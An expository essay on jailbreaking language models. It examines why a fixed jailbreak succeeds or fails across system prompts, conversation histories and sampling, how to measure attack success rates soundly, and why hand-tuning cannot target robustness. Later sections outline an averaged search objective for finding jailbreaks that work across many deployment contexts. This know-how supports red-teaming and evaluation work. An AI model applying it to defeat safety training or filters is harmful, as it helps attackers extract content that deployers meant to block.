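# Jailbreaks across system prompts, conversation histories and random sampling, and the limits of hand-tuning

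## What surrounds a jailbreak when it reaches a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People trade jailbreaks online, professional testers write them to find weak points before release, and researchers build programs that search for them automatically. In all three cases, the input reaches the model with other text around it. The company that deploys the model has usually placed its own instructions before the user's input, and a conversation may already be under way. Software also chooses the reply partly at random. An input that succeeds in a tester's chat window can therefore fail inside a product built on the same model. Context generality is the extent to which one fixed jailbreak keeps working as these conditions change. It is an open question whether people who write jailbreaks by hand have any way to aim for it.

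### One sequence of text

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), even though a chat window shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains the conversion. The developer's program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with the role of system, user or assistant. A chat template joins the list into one string, with control markers to show where messages begin or end, and usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the string. Without that final marker, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

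The system prompt normally comes first. It holds the deployer's instructions about the assistant's purpose, its tone and what it must avoid. In the guide's example, one sentence in the system prompt tells the model to answer as a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat, the model answers in pirate dialect, even though the question has nothing to do with pirates.

The conversation history comes next. The model keeps no record between requests. Anthropic calls the interface to its Claude models stateless by default, meaning that the caller sends the full history with each request. The history is therefore whatever text the caller supplies, and Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. In November 2026 the company added a beta option that keeps the conversation on its servers, according to its *Claude Platform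 release notes*, but the model still has to read the history.

These sequences can be very long. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 gives a default limit of one million tokens. The model also accepts new system messages in the middle of a conversation, and since September 2026 these messages can define new tools in a beta version of the interface.

The markers are supposed to indicate rank. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and the model may use information that arrives through a tool but should never follow instructions in it. The paper's experiments suggest that models track these ranks poorly. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role's markers enclosed a text. The training texts were identical under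 every marker, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as "reasoning" with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The model apparently identified who was speaking far more from style than from markers. If so, the markers do not isolate the parts of the sequence from one another, and text that comes before a jailbreak can affect how the model treats it.

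### Drawing the reply

The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and that token joins the sequence before the next step. Temperature, written T, controls the conversion. If token i has score z, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token scores two points higher. At temperature 1, it picks the refusal token 88% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and at 0 the software always takes the token with the higher score. A random seed is the number that starts the random draw, so the same seed should in principle give the same reply.

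A different system prompt or conversation history changes the scores, while a different seed changes only which token the software picks. If another system prompt closed the two-point gap, the chance of compliance would rise from 12% to 50%, but a new seed would leave it at 12%. A tester who gets one compliant answer cannot tell whether the chance was 12% or 50%.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending a large Qwen model the same harmless request, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs gave 80 different completions, and the most frequent one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City, and further differences followed.

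The completions differed because the server's traffic varied. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference is enough to change a close choice between two tokens. When the company replaced the relevant operations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning.

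Most people who test a commercial model have no such control. Microsoft offers a seed setting on a best-effort basis and warns that replies can vary even with the same seed. Cohere offers both seed and temperature settings but warns that a model update may invalidate a seed. Anthropic has removed the controls from its newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if the caller sets any temperature but the default, and Anthropic says temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. On the newer models, a tester can only run the same input repeatedly and count how often the jailbreak works.

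### Safety training, jailbreaks and how studies score them

After its initial training, a model continues almost any text, including harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse some harmful requests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) name two of the standard methods in *JailbreakRadar*. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The other is red teaming, in which testers attack the model so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. This training shifts the scores described above so that refusal is more probable after a harmful request, but it doesn't guarantee refusal for every text that might surround the request. Some products add separate filters. Claude Opus 5, for example, ships with classifiers for cybersecurity requests, so a jailbreak on that subject has to get past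 both the classifiers and the model.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), which Chu and colleagues define as the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Earlier studies often searched replies for fixed phrases or asked another language model for a verdict. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to label each reply on three aspects, and they report that it did better than the older methods when checked against human annotators.

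Their study shows how much the meaning of an ASR depends on the number of replies sampled per question and on how often the model answers without a jailbreak. They tested 17 attack methods on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. For 16 of the methods, they took only the single most likely reply to each prompt. The remaining method leaves the question unchanged and varies the generation settings, so they collected 50 replies per question and counted a success if any of them qualified. Both results are called ASR, although 50 tries give an attacker far more chances than one. Llama 3, which they describe as well aligned, scored 0.39 on the bare questions, with no jailbreak attached. An ASR of 0.5 on that model would be much weaker evidence that a jailbreak works than the same figure on a model that refuses every bare question.

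People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it used to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by what the attacker targets. A jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection targets an application, exploiting the way it joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. The typical case today is an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions, for instance to send a private file to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing harmful, and safety training does not forbid sending files as such, but the instruction to send this one came from an attacker instead of the user.

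Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking role, though they say jailbreaking as a whole is broader. A hidden instruction on a web page could also ask for forbidden content, which would make it a jailbreak delivered through a tool. Context generality depends on whether a fixed input gets the model to produce what it was supposed to refuse, whichever channel carries the input.

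### What an agent adds

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to April 2024, divides an agent's inner workings into perception (taking in and reformatting the input), a "brain" (the language model that reasons and plans) and action (calls to outside tools). Around these it places memory, an environment and other agents, all of which the agent interacts with. Agent products have changed a great deal since then, but the division is still useful.

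Nearly all of this reaches the model as more text. Tool descriptions and whatever the tools return are added to the sequence. Memory is stored material, perhaps from a conversation weeks earlier, that software looks up and inserts. In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. By October 2026, Anthropic offered, in beta, an agent that can write a program to run many other agents in phases and combine their results. Later agents in such a chain may receive text that no person has written or read.

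The software around the model can also limit what a successful jailbreak achieves. In the same month, Anthropic restricted the web-fetch tool of its managed agents to addresses that had already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. If a jailbroken model tried to fetch any other address, it would get an error.

An agent configuration is the system prompt, role, tools, memory settings and surrounding software with which somebody runs a model. A context is one agent configuration together with one conversation history. Deng and colleagues observe that the variety of environments agents run in can make their behaviour inconsistent. This applies to refusals too.

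### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers sometimes call a jailbreak universal, and the word can mean three different things:

- **Across requests.** The same wording works whichever harmful request it accompanies.
- **Across models.** The same wording works on models from different developers. Researchers also call this transferability.
- **Across contexts and samples.** The same wording works on one model whatever system prompt and history precede it, and keeps working when the tester runs it again.

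Papers often mean one of the first two kinds of universality. Context generality is universality across contexts and samples, and evidence for the other kinds does not establish it. For example, Chu and colleagues tested a human-written jailbreak from a website where visitors voted for their favourites. It had an ASR of 0.99 on GPT-3.5 and 1.00 on DeepSeek-V3, so it worked for practically every forbidden question put to those two models. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 its ASR was 0.00, so it was close to universal across requests but not across models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. These results don't show whether the jailbreak works across contexts or samples, because the comparison varied only the question, the attack and the model, and took one reply each time. The jailbreak might have worked just as well on GPT-3.5 deployed as a bank's help desk assistant, or it might have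 failed.

How an attacker found the input may matter too. A person hand-tunes a jailbreak by writing it, trying it, reading the reply and revising. An optimised jailbreak comes from an automatic search that scores many candidates against a stated objective. Some of the searches that Chu and colleagues tested change candidates at random or use genetic algorithms, and others use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Many searches start from jailbreaks that people wrote, so the two kinds overlap. But the designer of a search can explicitly include success across many contexts in its objective.

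### One input in three deployments

In this example, the same 300-token jailbreak reaches the same model in three places. The lengths below are invented, but none is unusual.

| | Empty chat | Customer-service agent | Long coding session |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | Company role, permitted topics, tone | Working rules for a programming assistant |
| Tools | None | Order lookup, refunds | File editing, command line, web search |
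| Earlier messages | None | Two exchanges about a late parcel | Dozens of requests, replies and corrections |
| Inserted material | None | The customer's account record | Source files, error logs, web pages |
| Whole sequence | About 310 tokens | About 4,000 tokens | About 150,000 tokens |
| Jailbreak's share | Nearly all | 7.5% | 0.2% |

In an empty chat, the model's response depends almost entirely on the jailbreak and the model's training. Testing there also takes the fewest resources, and it is a natural setting for writing a jailbreak by hand.

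A customer-service agent's system prompt might limit it to discussing little besides orders. A jailbreak that gets past the model's safety training may still get only a polite offer to help with a parcel, because the system prompt makes that reply likely for any off-topic message. A judge would record the jailbreak as a failure, though safety training may have played no part in the response.

The coding session is harder to predict. The model has spent hours doing as the user asked, which might make it more likely to comply with the next request. But a jailbreak written to open a conversation might just as easily look so out of place after 150,000 tokens of code that the model treats it as stray text or an attack. If the software shortens old messages to save space, the history will also be different an hour later.

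A tester who runs the input once in each of the three places samples each reply from a different probability distribution. If the customer-service agent refuses, the reason could be its list of permitted topics, the account record, the conversation about the parcel, or random sampling, in which case the agent might comply on a second attempt.

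## How to define and measure success across contexts

Take one fixed input x, including the harmful request it carries, and give it to a model that runs under agent configuration s after conversation history h. Sample a reply, go back to the same s and h, and sample another. Over many runs, the proportion of successful jailbreaks settles toward a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x; s, h) = \Pr(x \text{ succeeds} \mid s, h)$$

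Only the random sampling varies here. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) begin their theory of jailbreaking in much the same way, treating a model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over replies, with the temperature and other sampling settings fixed in advance. These settings have to stay fixed because p depends on them, as the earlier two-token example showed.

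An ASR from repeated runs in one context estimates p for that context alone. Context generality concerns how p changes with s and h, so a tester has to summarize many values of p in one or two figures. There are three natural ways to do this, and they can rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

### Average, worst case and share above a threshold

The tester first has to specify which contexts count and how common each is. This distribution, D, might come from a company's logs of real sessions, or from a list of system prompts and conversations that a researcher wrote.

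The average is the expected value of p over D:

$$\mathrm{Avg}(x) = \mathrm{E}_{(s,h)\sim D}\,[\,p(x;s,h)\,]$$

The average success rate is the chance that a single attempt works in a context drawn at random from the distribution D. It suits somebody who sends the same input once to many products and wants to know how many it will work on. The result depends heavily on D. Suppose a jailbreak always works in an empty chat and never works on an agent. Its average is 90% if nine in ten contexts are empty chats and the rest are agents, but 10% if those proportions are reversed.

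The worst case is the lowest p in a set C of contexts:

$$\mathrm{Worst}(x) = \min_{(s,h)\in C}\; p(x;s,h)$$

"Worst" here means worst for the attacker, so the worst context is the one with the lowest p. A company protecting its products would worry about the one with the highest p. A claim that a jailbreak works everywhere depends on the lowest p, however common each context is. Agent Smith, which presents an attack on groups of simulated agents, sets a condition of this type by requiring success for all histories. Testing can refute such a claim but can hardly establish it. If 1% of contexts block a jailbreak completely, a tester who draws 100 contexts at random has a 37% chance of drawing none that block it.

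The third measure is the share of contexts in which p exceeds a threshold t:

$$\mathrm{Share}_t(x) = \Pr_{(s,h)\sim D}\,[\,p(x;s,h) > t\,]$$

One measure of success is the proportion of deployments in which an attacker can depend on the jailbreak, meaning that its probability of success per attempt, p, is above a chosen threshold. The right threshold depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone with one attempt might want p above 90%, while someone who can retry hundreds of times could manage with 1%.

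In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare the same three options for image classifiers that must label pictures correctly even after small changes. Training for good average performance leaves a classifier brittle. Training against the worst possible change makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of this loss. As a compromise, they try to minimise the share of pictures on which random changes cause errors more often than a set tolerance allows. With contexts in place of pictures and random samples in place of random changes, this is the share above a threshold, which an attacker wants to be high.

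### Two jailbreaks with the same success rate

Suppose jailbreak A always succeeds in half of all contexts and never in the rest, while jailbreak B succeeds half the time in every context. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average p | 50% | 50% |
| Worst case | 0% | 50% |
| Share of contexts with p above 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of contexts with p above 90% | 50% | 0% |
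| At least one success in ten tries in one context | 50% | 99.9% |
| Ten successes in a row in one context | 50% | 0.1% |

The last two rows follow from the definitions. Retrying A in the same context changes nothing, because the context determines the outcome. Each try of B has an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. The chance that all ten succeed is the same.

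An attacker who can retry unnoticed should prefer B, which will get through in almost any context, while one who needs the input to work every time should prefer A and look for the half of contexts where it does. Since the better choice depends on the attacker's situation, it would be odd to call either one simply "more general".

Suppose jailbreak A always works in half of all contexts and never works in the rest, while jailbreak B works half the time in every context. A tester who runs each jailbreak once in each of ten randomly chosen contexts cannot tell them apart, because both will succeed about five times, with the same spread around five. Running each jailbreak twice per context begins to separate them, because A's two results in a context will always agree, while B's will agree only half the time.

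### Splitting the variance

Statisticians have a standard way to express the difference between A and B. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of the scores over all contexts and samples then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between contexts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{within contexts}}$$

For both jailbreaks the total is 0.25. All of it lies between contexts for A and within contexts for B.

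Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this split to ordinary tests of language models, where the units are exam questions instead of contexts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. The mathematics carries over directly. If a tester draws n contexts at random and runs the jailbreak K times in each, the variance of the estimated average is

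$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{K}\right)$$

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. With ten contexts and 100 runs in each, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for B and 16 points for A, and A's would be the same with one run in each context. A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report 1.6 points for both, which is ten times too small for A.

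Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this situation, which account for correlation between results from the same group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. Contexts can also form clusters. If the system prompt determines whether the jailbreak works, a tester may learn little more from twenty conversation histories under one system prompt than from a single history.

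Some testers lower the temperature to remove randomness, but Miller advises against this. Suppose that at temperature 1 the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the first token decides whether the model complies. The variance is then 1/12 between contexts and 1/6 within them. At temperature 0, every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The within-context variance disappears, but the between-context variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated sampling can no longer reduce any of it. The jailbreak now looks like A, even though people who use the model at temperature 1 will see something different. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average, which goes from 2/3 to 3/4 in another of Miller's examples.

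Wang points out that rerunning a fixed set of items and looking at the spread, a common way to measure noise, captures only the prediction part. That is enough if the tester cares only about those items. For example, a bank that tests a jailbreak against its own help desk assistant may have no interest in other system prompts. A claim about contexts in general needs the between-context part, which a tester can estimate only by sampling contexts.

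Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise when comparing two models on the same questions, and prediction noise can be averaged away. This finding may not hold for jailbreaks, because contexts could vary more or less than exam questions do. Wang's advice on pairing still applies, so someone comparing two jailbreaks should run both in the same contexts. On a 164-question programming test, two models that score around 50% need to differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Pairing the results question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

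### Precursors in image and text classification

Researchers made inputs that work across many conditions for image classifiers years before they did so for chatbots. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern of pixel changes that would make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. They call a pattern universal if it changes the label on at least a proportion 1 − δ of images from a stated distribution. Because the classifier always gives the same image the same label, the success probability p for each image is either 0 or 1, so the average of p equals the share of images with p above a threshold.

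Each pattern was built from 10,000 training images and then tested on 50,000 new ones. Across six classifiers, patterns under one of two size limits fooled the classifier on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new images. The rates on the original 10,000 were almost identical, so the patterns had not merely adapted to those images. Even a pattern built from 500 images fooled one classifier on more than 30% of the new ones.

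Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, kept the object fixed and varied the conditions around it, which is closer to the problem of contexts. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when photographed from another angle. Athalye and colleagues developed a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, it samples random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, and adjusts the object's surface to raise the average chance of the wrong label over the sample. Its objective has the same form as the average of p over D, with transformations in place of contexts.

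In the best-known result, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A baseball made the same way was labelled as an espresso in 59 of 100. In simulation, 200 objects succeeded from an average of 83.4% of random viewpoints, but the standard deviation between objects was 21.7 points, and some did far worse than the average. A method's good average therefore does not guarantee that any particular input it produces will work reliably.

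Athalye and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. They also note that the distribution can be too wide. No image survives a transformation that replaces every pixel at random. The equivalent for a language model would be software that deletes the jailbreak before the model reads it. If C includes such a context, every jailbreak has a worst-case success rate of zero, so a worst-case claim is meaningful only if the limits of C are stated. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues also found that earlier universal perturbations, which work across images, were not inherently robust to transformations such as changes in viewpoint.

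Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short token strings that would push a model toward a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset. The objective was again an average over inputs, and they built the strings on one part of the data and tested them on another. Placing three words before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

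The researchers searched for a string that would make GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. They first averaged over many possible user inputs, but later left those inputs out of the search and got similar results. A string can apparently work in contexts that the search didn't include, so success in new contexts doesn't prove that somebody aimed for it. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome, and because the string came before the user's text, whereas a jailbreak usually comes after a system prompt and perhaps a long history.

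### When two success rates can be compared

Jailbreak studies use the name ASR for several different quantities, whereas the precursors mostly reported one kind of success rate, which their readers understood. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons between ASRs are therefore unsound. They treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. For a comparison to be sound, the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must estimate its own probability accurately (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

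Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B. Huang's team reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which varies only the sampling settings, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to search for a suffix to add to the request. But they collected 392 replies to each request for their own method, eight at each of 49 settings, and only one for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They counted their method as successful if the reply that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies will include at least one success 98% of the time.

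Chouldechova and colleagues then ran 100 requests on two Llama 2 models, with 49 replies per request at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance per reply can add up to a large one over 49 tries. As with A and B, the average barely changed while the distribution did, though here the distribution is across requests rather than contexts.

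They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak attached, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had an ASR of 0.88 on that model. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that gets many attempts should have to beat repeating the question without a jailbreak.

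On validity, Chouldechova and colleagues have two complaints. One is that many "harmful" test questions are harmless. They checked Chu's ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy from the time, and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. This may explain part of the high ASRs on bare questions described earlier. Their other complaint concerns judges. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

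$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

They give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models.

The same thing could happen between contexts. A judge might misread a customer-service agent's clipped replies more often than a plain chatbot's, and the tester would record a difference between contexts that doesn't exist. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. With an FPR of 5%, ten failed attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success, so A could seem to work occasionally in contexts where it never does.

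*Comparison requires valid measurement* includes the system prompt in its definition of a system's configuration, but the measures that Chouldechova and colleagues catalogue from the literature don't include context generality. When a study uses several configurations or repeats, the usual measure is whether at least one attempt succeeded. A jailbreak that works in only one configuration out of 49 would therefore count as a full success, though a claim of generality requires success across many. Their distinction between "in-sample" and "transfer" results doesn't measure context generality either, because it concerns whether the harmful requests or the model are new, and the system prompt can stay the same throughout.

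### What a study has to report

A study that claims its results hold across contexts should therefore describe its distribution of contexts in enough detail for others to draw new ones, including where the system prompts and histories came from, how long they are, and how much weight each type gets. Chouldechova and colleagues make the related point that comparing two categories of harmful request is meaningful if the requests follow real use, and much less so if a researcher made up a list for each. A made-up list of contexts is still useful for finding weaknesses, but an average over it is not an estimate for deployed products.

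The study also needs held-out contexts. Suppose an attacker tries 100 candidate jailbreaks in the same ten contexts, and each candidate, like A, works in half of all contexts, independently of the others. There is a 66% chance that at least one will succeed in at least nine of the ten, but its success rate in new contexts will be about half. The held-out set should contain system prompts that were absent during development, because new histories under familiar system prompts are a much weaker test. If the claim covers new kinds of deployment, such as coding agents when the jailbreak was developed on chatbots, the held-out set has to include those too.

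The number of repeats per context depends on the claim. To estimate only the average, a tester with a fixed budget should run many contexts once each. That design is useless for estimating the share of contexts above a threshold, as A and B show. Even a p of 0.75 would produce ten successes in ten runs more than 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that p exceeds 0.9 in a single context, a tester needs at least 29 runs, even if all of them succeed. Fifty contexts at 29 runs each require 1,450 replies for one jailbreak. The study should publish the count for each context, since readers can't recover A or B from a pooled total.

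A study should state the criteria, model and settings of the judge that scores the replies, and its error rates against human labels for each type of context. It should also report how often the bare request succeeds in the same contexts, with the same number of repeats.

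## Why hand-tuning gives little to aim with

The argument that hand-tuning cannot aim at context generality has four steps:

1. Context generality depends on p, the chance of success, in many different contexts.
2. The person usually sees replies from only one context.
3. There are usually too few replies to estimate p accurately even there.
4. The person therefore cannot tell whether a revision raised or lowered p in other contexts, and has no reason to keep the revisions that raised it.

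Step 2 describes a habit that a person could change, but step 3 is arithmetic. The conclusion is about hand-tuning as a procedure, so a wording tuned in one chat window may still happen to work in most others.

A person reads whole replies, which carry more information than a pass or a fail. The model may cite a rule when it refuses, comply in part, or misunderstand the request. But to use that information, the person has to guess why the model replied as it did, and studies of ordinary prompt writing suggest that this is hard. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), people wrote instructions for a language model meant to remove unwanted comments. Many struggled to improve their first prompt because the model behaved unpredictably. One participant could only guess that a phrase about harmful descriptions had misled it. Others were surprised when the model left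 up comments they had pasted into the prompt as examples. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) had similarly examined how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts. Professional red-teamers have far more practice, but they work against a model that its developer trained to refuse them.

### What a few replies can establish

Suppose a wording succeeds ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is p to the tenth power, which falls to 5% when p is about 74%. So 74% is a 95% lower bound on p. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen a model's input, uses a stricter two-sided version of the bound, which for N successes in N runs is

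$$(\alpha/2)^{1/N}$$

With α at 0.05, ten successes in ten trials give a lower bound of 69% on the jailbreak's success rate. It takes at least six successes in six trials to push the bound above 50%, so five out of five is compatible with a jailbreak that fails slightly more often than it works.

Jailbreak A from the previous section will succeed ten times out of ten in any context where it works at all. The 74% bound would be correct for that context, but it would not apply to the half of contexts where A never works.

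Comparing two wordings takes many more runs. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each wording is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, which detects a real difference of the assumed size four times in five. For success rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives about 200 runs of each wording. With three runs of each, the better wording scores higher only 38% of the time. The two tie 47% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the remaining 15%.

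Small improvements are easy to miss when hand-tuning, but large ones are much easier to see. A revision that raises p from 20% to 90% will usually show up within a handful of runs, which is why hand-tuning works as well as it does in the chat window where it happens.

Careful estimates of success rates use far larger samples. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs 103 runs to confirm that a jailbreak exceeds a 75% bar when its true rate is 85%. This is about half of 200 because the attacker compares one estimate with a fixed number and the test is one-sided. *The Great Pretender* (2026) bases its confidence intervals on 5,000 results, from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. At an observed rate of 50%, the margin of error is then about 1.4 percentage points either way. For five successes in ten runs, the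 same type of interval extends from 24% to 76%. But the narrow interval is for the average over all 1,000 prompts, each of which contributes only five results. It also treats those five as independent, which probably makes it too narrow, for the reason Miller gives about results from the same group.

### Lucky wordings

Hand-tuning also involves choosing among many wordings, and the winner of a noisy contest often owes its score to luck. Suppose a person tries 50 wordings, three times each, and every one of them truly works 20% of the time. The chance that a given wording scores three out of three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

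$$1-(1-0.2^3)^{50} \approx 33\%$$

A third of the people in this position would therefore find a wording that had not yet failed but would fail in four out of five later attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, with no jailbreak attached. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge built on the Qwen3 model. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the judge may have counted too many successes. The wording never changed, so any successes were due to luck in sampling. A person who had made a small edit before each attempt would naturally have credited the last edit.

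Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a comparison. On another small model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that keeps rewording the request with one that places it in a fixed fictional setting. The rewording method led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the other method only one. When both could collect at most five, it trailed by 50 points. The rewording method also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal. People who tune by hand may not count their attempts, and they are likely to give a promising wording more tries than others.

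Retesting the winners removes most of this luck with modest extra testing. Timm and colleagues first try each jailbreak on eight harmful requests from one subject area and keep it if it works on at least four. They then try the survivors on 24 new requests and keep those that work on at least half. Finally, they try the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in that area and keep those that work on at least 75%. If 50 wordings each worked on 20% of requests, the chance that any of them would pass the first two stages is about 0.3%. Those two stages would take roughly 470 replies, compared with 150 for trying each wording three times.

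The retests use new requests but keep the surrounding context the same. This procedure would give a reliable estimate for one chat window but no information about a customer-service agent.

### Scoring a wording by its average

An automatic search needs a score for every candidate, and its designer decides what goes into the score. To aim at context generality, the designer can draw n contexts from the distribution D and look for the input with the highest average success rate over all of them:

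$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x; s_i, h_i)$$

This score estimates the average from the previous section using a sample. A wording has to work in many contexts to score well, because an improvement confined to one context can raise the score by at most 1/n. The invented figures below compare two revisions of a wording when n is 50.

| | Success in the tester's own context | Success in each of 49 others | Average over all 50 |
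|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Narrow revision | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Broad revision | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A person working in the first context would reasonably keep the narrow revision, given the available evidence, but a search using the average would keep the broad one.

Researchers have already used objectives of this form, mostly with harmful requests in place of contexts. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) describes both finding the best addition to a single request and finding one addition that minimises the total loss over a set of requests. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) averages the loss over a batch of requests. In both papers, the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a chosen compliant reply, which gives the search a finer signal than success or failure. If a change raises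 the chance of compliance from 1% to 3%, a person who samples three replies will still see three refusals 91% of the time. A search with access to the model's probabilities can detect the improvement without sampling. Many commercial models do not expose those probabilities, so searches against them have to sample replies too.

The average has weaknesses too. It doesn't show the worst case, as jailbreak A illustrated. A search can also overfit to the contexts in the sample if there are few of them, and only testing on held-out contexts will reveal this.

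The score also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while their Qwen3 judge counted four. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. A search using the phrase-matching judge could have optimized for such replies across every context in its sample, whereas a person reading them would have noticed the problem within minutes.

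### Separating the author from the test

So far, the comparison has been between a person who uses one context and a machine that uses many. Whether a person or a machine does the work is separate from how many contexts are used, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Scored in one context | Scored in many contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes it** | Ordinary hand-tuning in a chat window | A person revises the wording and checks the average on an automated test set |
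| **A machine writes it** | A search that maximises success in one context | A search that maximises the averaged objective |

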